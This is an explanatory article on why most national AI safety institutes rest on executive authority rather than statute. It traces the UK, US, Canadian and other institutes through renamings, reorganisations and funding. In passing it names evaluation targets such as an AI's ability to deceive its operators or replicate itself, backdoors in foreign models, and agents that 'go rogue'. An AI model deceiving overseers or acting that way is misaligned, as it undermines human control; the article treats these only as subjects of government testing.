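# The legal mandates of national AI safety institutes: why most rest on executive authority and not on statute

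## What the institutes are and what a legal mandate consists of

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that studies and tests advanced AI models for serious risks, whatever its official name. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France have since set up their own. The work centres on evaluation. Researchers give a model a series of tasks to find out what it can do, such as whether it can give someone real help in planning a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. They also test how easily a user can get round the developer's safeguards.

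The institutes focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and want to test them before public release. This is called pre-deployment evaluation, and it requires access to models that are still on their developers' own computers. Unusually for public bodies with a safety task, none of the seven institutes can order a developer to hand over a model, and only South Korea's is written into law. They test what companies agree to show them. How much that matters depends on what a legal mandate is, and people use the term for several different things.

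The earliest official description of the job is in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the technology secretary presented to Parliament. The new body's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. The paper listed four areas for the early tests: dual-use capabilities, which are skills with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as biology or hacking; effects on society, including manipulation and bias; the strength of a system's safeguards; and signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or to replicate on its own.

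Ministers were just as explicit that the institute would not certify any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Models would not pass or fail its evaluations, and a developer could release one immediately after a worrying result.

### From Bletchley Park to an international network

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, traces the model to a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023. That November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, timing the change to coincide with an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

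In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union said that the most serious risks arise at the "frontier" of AI. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns and resolved to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of ten countries, without China, met with the European Union and leaders from ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment both before and after deployment, and that governments have an increasing role in ensuring that outsiders do some of the testing. Governments only "recognise" and "plan", each within its own legal framework, and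 no company took on a duty that a court could enforce.

The same ten countries and the European Union met again at the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they welcomed the creation of "public and/or government-backed institutions", including safety institutes, and declared a shared ambition to link them in a network. In the companion text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), participants supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes and other relevant institutions "including supervisory bodies". The summits therefore spread the idea of an institute without settling how much legal power one should have, and a government that wanted a regulator could have cited Seoul in support.

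The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as "technical organisations" and commits them to research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, always "in line with our mandates". The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not members. Kenya took the last of the initial places, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

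In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator, as the UK government announced in a press release of 9 December, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network still has the same ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account by the British institute, UK AISI, of the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists them all under the new name and presents the network's first joint guidance, on good practice for outside evaluators. The network has no authority over its members or over companies.

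### The seven institutes

In the table below, the founding instrument is the document or decision that created an institute, such as a ministerial announcement, an executive order or an article of an Act. The host body is the department, agency or university in which the institute sits and whose staff and budget it uses. An institute without its own legal personality, which is the capacity to sign a contract or employ someone, must also use its host's.

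| Country | Date | Host body | Founding instrument | Current name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2 November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Ministerial announcement and policy paper | AI Security Institute |
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce | Commerce Department announcement | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
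| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Designation of an existing centre | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Ministerial announcement | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
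| South Korea | Announced May 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government announcement, later an article of the AI Framework Act | AI Safety Institute |
| France | After October 2024 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | Government announcement | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The British date comes from the government's statement at Bletchley. Araujo and colleagues give the months for the United States and Japan. The dates for Singapore, Canada and South Korea come from *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview by Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory. France's INESIA can be dated only to after October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues still listed an "AI Evaluation Center" as the French equivalent.

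The "Current name" column also shows a move away from the word "safety". The British, American and French bodies do not have it in their titles, and neither does the network, but the institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea do. FedScoop, a news site that covers US government technology, reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that the American standards agency has also dropped the word from the name of its industry consortium, a group of about 280 organisations founded alongside the American institute.

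### What the first institutes had in common

Araujo and colleagues examined the British, American and Japanese institutes, which they call the first wave, and found that they shared three traits. They were technical bodies inside government, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI rather than general responsibility for everything a state does about AI, and they had no regulatory powers.

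At least the British and American institutes had real technical expertise. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher. The institutes differed widely in scale and ambition. By October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff. Japan had announced that its institute would build on others' evaluations and do no research and development of its own.

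Being part of government also gave the institutes advantages that did not depend on legal powers. Some tests need secret knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, and the UK government argued in its founding paper that only states can run them. Araujo and colleagues add that public status probably made it easier to negotiate access to models, because a company that refused might expect stricter measures. That is plausible, but they do not document a case.

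The argument about mandates depends on the institutes' lack of regulatory powers. The survey's summary says "No regulatory powers", while its body text says more carefully that the institutes have "typically not been granted hard regulatory powers so far". The finding partly reflects which bodies the survey includes in the first wave. It excludes the EU AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, because that office has a much broader and stronger mandate and regulates the AI market. The survey does establish that three governments all built the weaker kind of body within a few months of each other. Digital Watch, writing after the network's first meeting, likewise found that only the European office had regulatory authority among a longer list of bodies.

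Araujo and colleagues overstate the institutes' position in one place in their survey, where they credit them with "adding teeth to the requirements for companies to provide access to their models". Britain had no such requirement. Leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access, and in the founding paper the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

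The survey also collects criticisms of the institute model. Some analysts think the focus on safety is too narrow and neglects fairness or competitiveness, and others think the institutes duplicate the work of existing standards organisations. A third criticism, that the institutes are too close to industry, follows fairly directly from their lack of legal power to demand access to AI models. As Iyer (2024) points out in *From Safety to Innovation*, the institutes need good relations with AI companies to get that access, which makes the worry about undue industry influence hard to dispel.

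### Three questions inside the word "mandate"

Saying that an institute "lacks a legal mandate" could mean that no law created it, that it has no official task, or that companies may ignore it. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to ask separately what created the institute, what it may do, and what it can require others to do.

An institute can be created by statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, or by executive authority, which is the power of ministers, presidents and departments to act without a new law. That power comes from the constitution, general departmental powers or existing statutes, so an institute that rests on it is still lawful and formal. Governments routinely set up units, taskforces and advisory bodies this way.

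The executive can also change the institutes it creates. On 14 February 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that covers his department. On 3 June 2025, the US commerce secretary announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither change required a legislative vote. Codification, which means writing an existing body into statute, would make at least some such changes harder, depending on what the statute fixed.

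An institute needs no special legal power for most of its daily work. It can hire researchers, rent computers, write guidance and publish results on much the same footing as a university laboratory. It can also test any model that its developer has made available for anyone to download. The institutes' international network chose such a model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for its first joint exercise, so the testers did not have to ask Meta for early access. According to a 2024 fact sheet on the network's launch from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosts the American institute, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the model's academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

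A body has an advisory mandate if it can test, research and recommend but cannot compel companies to act.

A binding power lets an institute give orders that a company must legally obey, such as to hand over information or stop a release. An institute with such powers, and the means to enforce them, has a regulatory mandate. *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, describes two powers the Canadian institute could have received. One was a power to compel access to a model when a company refuses to cooperate. The other was pre-market approval, which would let the institute block the release of a system that failed to meet safety standards. Pre-market approval is much stronger, because an institute that could only compel access might find that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop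 its release.

The institutes use voluntary access agreements instead of such powers. A developer agrees to let an institute test its models and can withdraw without legal penalty.

### Where each institute stands

The grid shows that whether a body was created by statute or by a minister does not determine whether it has binding powers. The EU AI Office belongs in the comparison, although it is not one of the seven institutes.

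| | No binding powers | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Created by the executive alone** | UK (ministers); Canada (ministers); United States (standards agency); Japan (IT agency); Singapore (existing centre); France (existing bodies) | None of the seven |
| **Created or later confirmed by statute** | South Korea (article of an Act) | EU AI Office (regulator) |

South Korea's legislature has provided for its institute in the country's AI Framework Act, which gives the institute a firmer legal basis than any of the other six has. The institute still has no power to compel developers. Legislators can give a body a permanent existence, a list of tasks and a budget line without giving it that power.

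The empty cell at the top right is a little more complicated. In a state under the rule of law, ministers cannot normally impose new duties on private companies by announcement, so binding powers nearly always come from a statute. But it need not be the statute that created the body. A legislature can give powers to a minister or a department, and the minister can then exercise them through a unit the minister set up. The European office came close to this arrangement. Digital Watch dates its launch to January 2024, when the Commission included it in a package of measures for AI start-ups. Its powers to investigate infringements and request corrective action come from a separate instrument, the EU's AI Act. If the Act had never mentioned the office, the Commission could presumably still have used it to do this work, and the office would then belong in the empty cell.

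Proposals to "put the institute into law" can therefore mean giving it a statutory basis (a move down the grid), giving it binding powers (a move to the right), or both. A statutory basis protects the institute from changes by the next minister, but it doesn't require a company to share a model. That takes a binding power, which another public body could hold just as well.

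## The United Kingdom and Canada: institutes created by ministers

Britain and Canada both have Westminster systems, in which ministers sit in Parliament, answer to it and act in the name of the Crown. "The Crown" here means the executive branch of the state, which is a legal person. It can sign contracts, hire people, rent offices, publish reports and give money away, much as a private citizen can, without needing an Act for each. So when a minister creates an institute, very little happens in law. Some civil servants are assigned to do certain work under the institute's name, using part of their department's money.

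### The Ram doctrine and its critics

British officials long traced this freedom to a memorandum of November 1945 by Sir Granville Ram, then the government's chief legislative draftsman, on whether a department needs legislation before it takes on new work. His answer, which lawyers call the Ram doctrine, was that a minister is an agent of the Crown and may do anything the Crown may do, unless a statute rules it out. He contrasted this with a corporation set up by statute, which has only the powers that statute gives it.

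The government did not publish the memorandum until 2003. Anthony Lester and Matthew Weait, writing in the journal *Public Law* that year, objected that the doctrine lets ministers extend their own functions without asking Parliament. The underlying disagreement is about whether the Crown is like a private person. Citizens may do whatever the law does not forbid because they are free by default, but critics argue that a government exists to serve the public and should be able to justify what it does. In its 2013 report *The Pre-emption of Parliament*, the House of Lords Constitution Committee largely sided with the critics, concluding that the phrase "Ram doctrine" describes the Crown's powers inaccurately and that people should stop using it.

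The courts have accepted that the powers exist without agreeing on how far they go. A 2008 case brought by Shrewsbury and Atcham Borough Council concerned ministers who had begun preparing to reorganise local government before Parliament passed the Act for it. The Court of Appeal let the preparations stand, but Lord Justice Carnwath thought ministers could use such powers only for the public benefit and for identifiably governmental purposes. Five years later, in a Supreme Court case about New London College, Lord Sumption accepted that the Crown can carry on the ordinary business of government without statutory authority, but he called the extent and legal basis of the power controversial.

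None of this seems likely to threaten UK AISI. Even on Carnwath's narrower view, finding out whether a new product could help someone build a biological weapon is a governmental purpose. The dispute matters more where ministers use the Crown's freedom in ways that harm other people's interests, which UK AISI mostly doesn't do because it tests what developers choose to show it.

Two limits matter more in practice, and the older is that ministers cannot coerce anyone without legal authority. In the *Case of Proclamations* (1610), the judges held that the king could not create a new offence by announcing it. In *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the court found that the king's messengers had trespassed when they searched a writer's house and took his papers, because no law authorised their warrant. An official who tried to seize a copy of an unreleased model without legal authority would face the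 same objection.

The other limit is that Parliament must approve each department's spending every year, but it does so under broad headings, so MPs can fund a unit without voting on whether it should exist. To stop ministers from building up permanent functions in this way, the Treasury and the Commons Public Accounts Committee agreed in 1932 that a department's continuing functions should normally rest on a specific statute, particularly where they commit money beyond a single year. The agreement, known as the Concordat, has exceptions, including for routine administration and for cheap or temporary services. It is a convention enforced by the Treasury, not the courts.

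### From a taskforce to an institute

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), UK AISI originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. By that autumn his government had a Frontier AI Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, with a research team and an external advisory board.

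The founding paper of November 2023 turned this taskforce into the institute with the words "As of today". The research team became the core of the institute, Hogarth stayed as chair and the advisory board continued. Policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) kept the rest of the taskforce's work, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. The UK government also promised the institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers.

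The paper was a command paper, which a minister presents to Parliament "by Command of His Majesty". This procedure informs Parliament and does not require a vote. Ministers did not cite a legal power in the paper, and they did not need one for most of what they described.

Ministers wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". This was a policy choice, since the government had already decided to regulate AI mainly through existing regulators. It was also the legal position, because a policy paper cannot give a body power over companies. The plans for sharing information reflect the same limit, as the government described them as voluntary.

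The convention on lasting spending is more awkward for the government. Ministers called the institute "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem". They had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce, and they promised the institute the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. On its face, a commitment this large and lasting is the kind for which the Concordat expects an Act.

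Ministers probably didn't need a new Act to create UK AISI, because section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 already allows a secretary of state to spend money on scientific research, and most of the institute's work fits that description. If that is the legal basis, the institute does rest on statute, but only on a general permission to fund science that Parliament gave almost sixty years before the institute was created. The 1965 Act does not mention the institute or protect it.

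UK AISI also has no legal personality of its own. It is part of a government department, so its staff work for the department and a minister is the legal party to its contracts. The same department sponsored the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funder of high-risk science, but Parliament created that agency as a separate corporation by an Act of 2022. The Act gave the agency a list of functions and barred ministers from dissolving it for ten years. A minister who wanted to close the agency before 2032 would have to go back to Parliament, but could close UK AISI by reassigning its staff.

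### The new name in 2025

Peter Kyle's decision to rename the institute in February 2025 was a first test of how much the executive could change alone. Kyle (2025) announced it in the first person in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament: "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute".

The change went beyond the name. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which other parts of his department handled. He presented the new name as a better fit for priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which the government listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy among the subjects for early tests.

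The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, gives a third account, in which the renaming broadened the mandate to include cybersecurity threats and hostile uses of AI. (The entry also dates the change to January 2025, a month too early.) Accounts therefore differ on whether the remit stayed the same, shrank or grew. If an Act had listed the institute's functions, anyone could have compared the minister's statement with the list. No Act does, so the current minister decides the remit.

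Kyle did make practical changes. He announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crime and security, and he named fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns. He promised closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. He also wanted the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Ministers can arrange the new team and the closer work by reassigning staff. Testing closed models still requires the developer's agreement, because those models stay on the developer's computers.

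### The end of the department in 2026

A much larger test came in July 2026, when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, the department that housed the institute. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, announced the changes on his behalf in a written statement to Parliament on 21 July, and said they would take practical effect that day "where possible" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, Civil Service World). The next day the Cabinet Office published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), which set out where DSIT's functions would go. Science and innovation would go to an enlarged business department, and telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service to the culture department. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and UK AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports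 the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government.

A Prime Minister can do this because British Acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. Any secretary of state can exercise them, and the Prime Minister decides which of them does what. The government settles remaining matters, such as property, contracts and the legal identity of each minister's office, through an Order in Council under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, a formal decision that the monarch makes on ministers' advice.

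The order usually comes after the change. Sunak created DSIT in February 2023, but *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero, for Science, Innovation* (2023), the order that gave the reorganisation legal form, came into force only on 3 May. Its definition of business functions covers work that the government had "entrusted" to the new business secretary before the order existed. A trace of the same lag appears in 2026. The Privy Council (2026) recorded that Jonathan Reynolds took office on 21 July as "Secretary of State for Business Innovation, Science and Trade (Business and Trade)", and the words in brackets are probably the office's existing legal name.

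UK AISI was simpler to move than most of the department, because no Act had given it any functions to transfer. The Prime Minister's decision, announced in the written statement of 21 July, was therefore enough to move it. An order may later deal with the contracts that DSIT's ministers signed for the institute, but the move did not have to wait for it. An earlier written statement, *Machinery of Government* (Starmer, 2025), had already moved responsibility for the government's own cybersecurity in the opposite direction, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT, "effective immediately".

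The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. The fact sheet announced the move in the future tense, but by October the Cabinet Office was publishing news of the institute's international agreements as its own. The institute's place within the Cabinet Office is less clear. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the Prime Minister. Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* reported that several AI policy functions would move into that new office. The fact sheet places a new AI Taskforce there, but lists UK AISI only under the Cabinet Office. Lord Vallance became the taskforce's chair on 24 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Burnham set up the taskforce in the same way that Sunak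 had set up his own three years earlier.

The move had drawbacks. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and far more in lost productivity. Hogarth, still UK AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. He has an obvious interest in the matter, but the warning is serious because the institute's main asset is its researchers, whom AI companies would gladly hire. The move also brought the institute closer to power. Its new minister, Kanishka Narayan, attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was already advising the previous Prime Minister on AI.

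Parliament became involved afterwards. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee that covers science and technology, wrote to three secretaries of state to ask what the redistribution meant in practice, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*. The publications list for the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) shows a joint letter from the three ministers dated 8 September, seven weeks after the announcement, and a day of hearings on 15 September. Another committee, which was studying AI and the future of work, complained in a letter published by UK Parliament in September that it had asked in July to meet UK AISI and had waited almost two months for a date, which then fell in a parliamentary recess. Committees can question, criticise and embarrass ministers, and the Commons committee's later report, in November,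 did address the institute's legal position, but none of this gave MPs a vote on the move.

Ahead of the October 2026 Budget, the government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the sum in his Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Parliament still has to authorise the spending through the usual annual votes. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. If ministers set up that unit as they did UK AISI, its investigators will need either the companies' cooperation or the help of a body that already has legal powers.

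### Canada's three-part institute

François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's industry minister, launched the Canadian institute on 12 November 2024, also by announcement. Canadian ministers have much the same freedom as British ones to act for the Crown. In *J.E. Verreault & Fils v Quebec*, a 1970s case about a building contract, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a minister can sign a contract for the Crown without express statutory permission, unless legislation restricts that power.

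Canadian departments, however, usually have their own Acts. The institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, whose legal name is the Department of Industry. The Department of Industry Act gives its minister general responsibility for industry, technology and science, which is broad enough to cover an office that studies AI safety. But the Act does not mention such an office, so a minister could close it without breaching any duty to keep it.

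The institute is an arrangement between this office and two other organisations, each with a different legal footing. The National Research Council, the federal government's main research organisation, runs the projects that the government chooses, in fields such as cybersecurity. It is a corporation under the National Research Council Act, which already tasks it with scientific and industrial research. CIFAR, a charity once called the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, runs a programme in which independent researchers propose the projects. It had coordinated Canada's national AI strategy since 2017. It is outside government and takes part under a funding agreement, so ministers influence its work through the terms of the funding but cannot give its researchers orders.

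This structure makes the Canadian institute harder to describe than the British one, but in one respect more durable. If a future government closed the institute, the National Research Council and CIFAR would both still exist, with their researchers and most of their expertise. But neither can give the institute power over AI companies, because the National Research Council's statute is about doing research and CIFAR is a charity, which cannot require anyone to hand over a model.

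Canada set aside much less, C$50 million over five years, from the C$2.4 billion for AI in its April 2024 budget. As in Britain, a budget announcement is a plan, and the legal authority to spend comes from the appropriation Acts that Parliament passes each year. To fund CIFAR, the government also needs an agreement that sets out what CIFAR will do with the money.

Before the launch, the Schwartz Reisman Institute suggested that the new institute might combine research with regulation, as in the EU, because Canada's proposed AI law resembled the EU's. It also thought that an institute inside a single department would lack authority and reach, and pointed out that Canada did not yet have the legislation an institute would need to compel access to models. Champagne launched the institute without waiting for that legislation, and the bill lapsed two months later. The partnership with the National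 Research Council and CIFAR partly addressed the concern about reach, at least for research, but did not give the institute more authority.

Canada's institute has not been through an upheaval like the British one. In May 2025 a new Prime Minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as a dedicated minister for AI within the same departmental portfolio. The institute still had its original name in October 2026, when the two governments announced a new agreement in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. A Canadian government could move the institute as easily as Burnham moved UK AISI, because the Public Service Rearrangement and Transfer of Duties Act lets the cabinet transfer parts of the public service between departments by order.

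Ministers did not need legislation to make the October agreement. It renews a partnership that began in May 2024, six months before the Canadian institute existed. This was possible because the partners are the two governments, not the institutes. Under the agreement, British and Canadian officials will work on common security standards and exchange information about frontier models, using intelligence channels for sensitive reports. They will also explore swapping staff and coordinating their evaluations.

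## The United States: a centre inside a standards agency

An American president has nothing like the Crown's general freedom to act. Federal departments have only the powers that the Constitution or Congress gives them, so CAISI needs a basis in statute. That basis is the powers over standards and measurement that Congress gave to NIST, the Department of Commerce agency that hosts the centre, though the statute doesn't mention CAISI. In 2023 the president told the department to use those powers on advanced AI, and the department set up a unit to do it. Congress now funds that unit a year at a time.

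### The statutes, the order and the money

NIST dates from 1901, when Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards to look after the country's weights and measures. Congress has amended the founding Act many times and gave the agency its present name in 1988. The Act assigns the agency's functions to the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. These functions include researching measurement, developing test methods and working with companies on standards. NIST can publish a standard, but companies have to follow it only if another law or a contract requires them to.

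Congress added AI to NIST's mandate through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a large defence bill. The Act inserted a section on AI into NIST's own Act. That section requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and technical methods for AI and to write a voluntary framework for managing its risks. It also lets the director support research on measuring AI systems and sign cooperative agreements. These provisions comfortably cover an institute that tests models by agreement with developers, but not one that compels developers to provide them.

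The 2020 Act also provides for several AI bodies by name, including a White House coordinating office, a national advisory committee and an AI centre at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the government's weather and oceans agency. That agency is part of the Department of Commerce, so Congress could create an AI centre in the department by statute, but it did not provide for a safety institute in the Act.

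President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch and can direct agencies to use powers they already have. Biden told NIST to write guidelines for testing AI, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests.

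The order did not mention an AI safety institute. The Department of Commerce announced the institute two days later, on 1 November, at Biden's direction, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the Bletchley summit. Later accounts often merge the two steps. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*, for instance, says the order created the institute. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) more accurately reports that NIST established it after a directive from Biden.

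The last layer is funding. Each year Congress votes NIST a large sum for research and indicates how much of it may go to the centre. For fiscal 2026 this was up to $10 million, a ceiling that the department is not obliged to spend in full. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's actual funding for the year at about $15 million. The extra $5 million is half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies replace outdated computer systems.

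### Why the institute outlived the order

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. This ended the companies' duty to report on their largest models, because Biden had imposed that duty through the order. The institute, which depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, carried on. It rested on a decision by the commerce secretary under NIST's own Act, and the revocation left both in place.

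The law explains only why the institute did not close automatically. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with the new policy. Officials could then have closed the institute without asking Congress. They kept it, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it.

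FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". It would still evaluate models, help to write voluntary standards, make agreements with developers and act as the industry's main contact in government. But the department's list of tasks, which MeriTalk reproduces, shows a change of emphasis. Lutnick wanted the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to check foreign AI systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments.

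That last task, opposing certain foreign policies, is an odd one for a body that measures what models can do. Lutnick could add it because no statute defines the centre's job. The list also told the centre to lead *unclassified* evaluations of risks to national security, and the restriction to unclassified work became important a year later.

### The claim that Congress never allowed it

A few months before the revocation, some critics argued that the institute had no right to exist. Paul Winfree made this case in *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*, a 2024 opinion piece in National Review. Winfree runs the Economic Policy Innovation Center, a think tank, and was a budget official in Trump's first White House. He was responding to a letter in which large technology companies had asked Congress to write the institute into law.

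He argued that Congress had neither created the institute nor appropriated money for it, so the administration paid for it with money meant for other things. It used $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund and, he suggested, some of $337 million taken from a programme to bring broadband to rural homes. He also argued that the companies were asking for a regulator of their own choosing, which they could use against smaller competitors.

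The first part proves less than it seems to. Congress did not create the institute, but it does not have to create every unit inside a department. It gave NIST's functions to the commerce secretary, and a general law on departmental housekeeping, with origins in 1789, lets heads of departments organise how their staff carry out the work. The unit's work must fall within those functions, and testing AI models and publishing methods for doing so almost certainly does, especially since the 2020 Act, which Winfree does not discuss.

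His argument also depends heavily on describing the institute as a "regulatory agency", but the institute imposed no duties on companies. If it had, those duties would have been unlawful without a statute authorising them, because NIST's Act gives NIST no such power to delegate. The lack of duties also makes the legal question hard to bring to court, since a challenger normally has to show an injury, and a body that tests models by consent rarely causes one.

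Winfree could have given more attention to a rule that Congress passed in 1944, when Senator Richard Russell and his allies objected to a committee on employment discrimination that Franklin Roosevelt had set up by executive order. The rule prevents an agency that has existed for more than a year from paying its expenses out of general funds without a specific appropriation or authorisation. It serves much the same purpose as Britain's Concordat, but it is a statute. It is doubtful whether a small unit inside NIST counts as an "agency" under the rule. If it does, the institute would have needed its own line of funding by November 2024.

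Congress had arguably funded the institute already. The explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law of March 2024 allowed NIST to use up to $10 million to establish it. Such statements guide agencies but usually lack the force of law, so Winfree's claim that Congress had never appropriated anything is defensible only on a strict reading. Since then, a Republican Congress has provided for the renamed centre in the 2026 budget. The Supreme Court has been wary of treating appropriations as approval. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), it looked for a plain intention to grant the precise authority claimed. But the centre claims very little authority, and funding it by name is good evidence that Congress accepts its existence.

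The complaint about diverted funds is stronger. Federal law requires agencies to spend money on the purposes for which Congress provided it, and a new testing institute does not obviously qualify for money meant to replace old computers. The centre still receives money from that source. The broadband claim looks much weaker. Winfree wrote only that the institute "appears to be benefiting" from the broadband money, and its staff of about a dozen in late 2024 seems inconsistent with a sizeable share of $337 million.

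So the institute was probably lawful, but Winfree was right that Congress had not chosen to create it. He wanted Congress to reject any bill that would make it permanent. Congress has not passed such a bill, though a House committee advanced one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. The model made pre-deployment evaluation urgent for an administration that had mostly opposed regulating AI. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers, but its third section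 sets up a way for officials to see new models early.

Officials use a classified benchmark of how good models are at cyber operations to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it next.

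The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, so the government may see a model well before the public does. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

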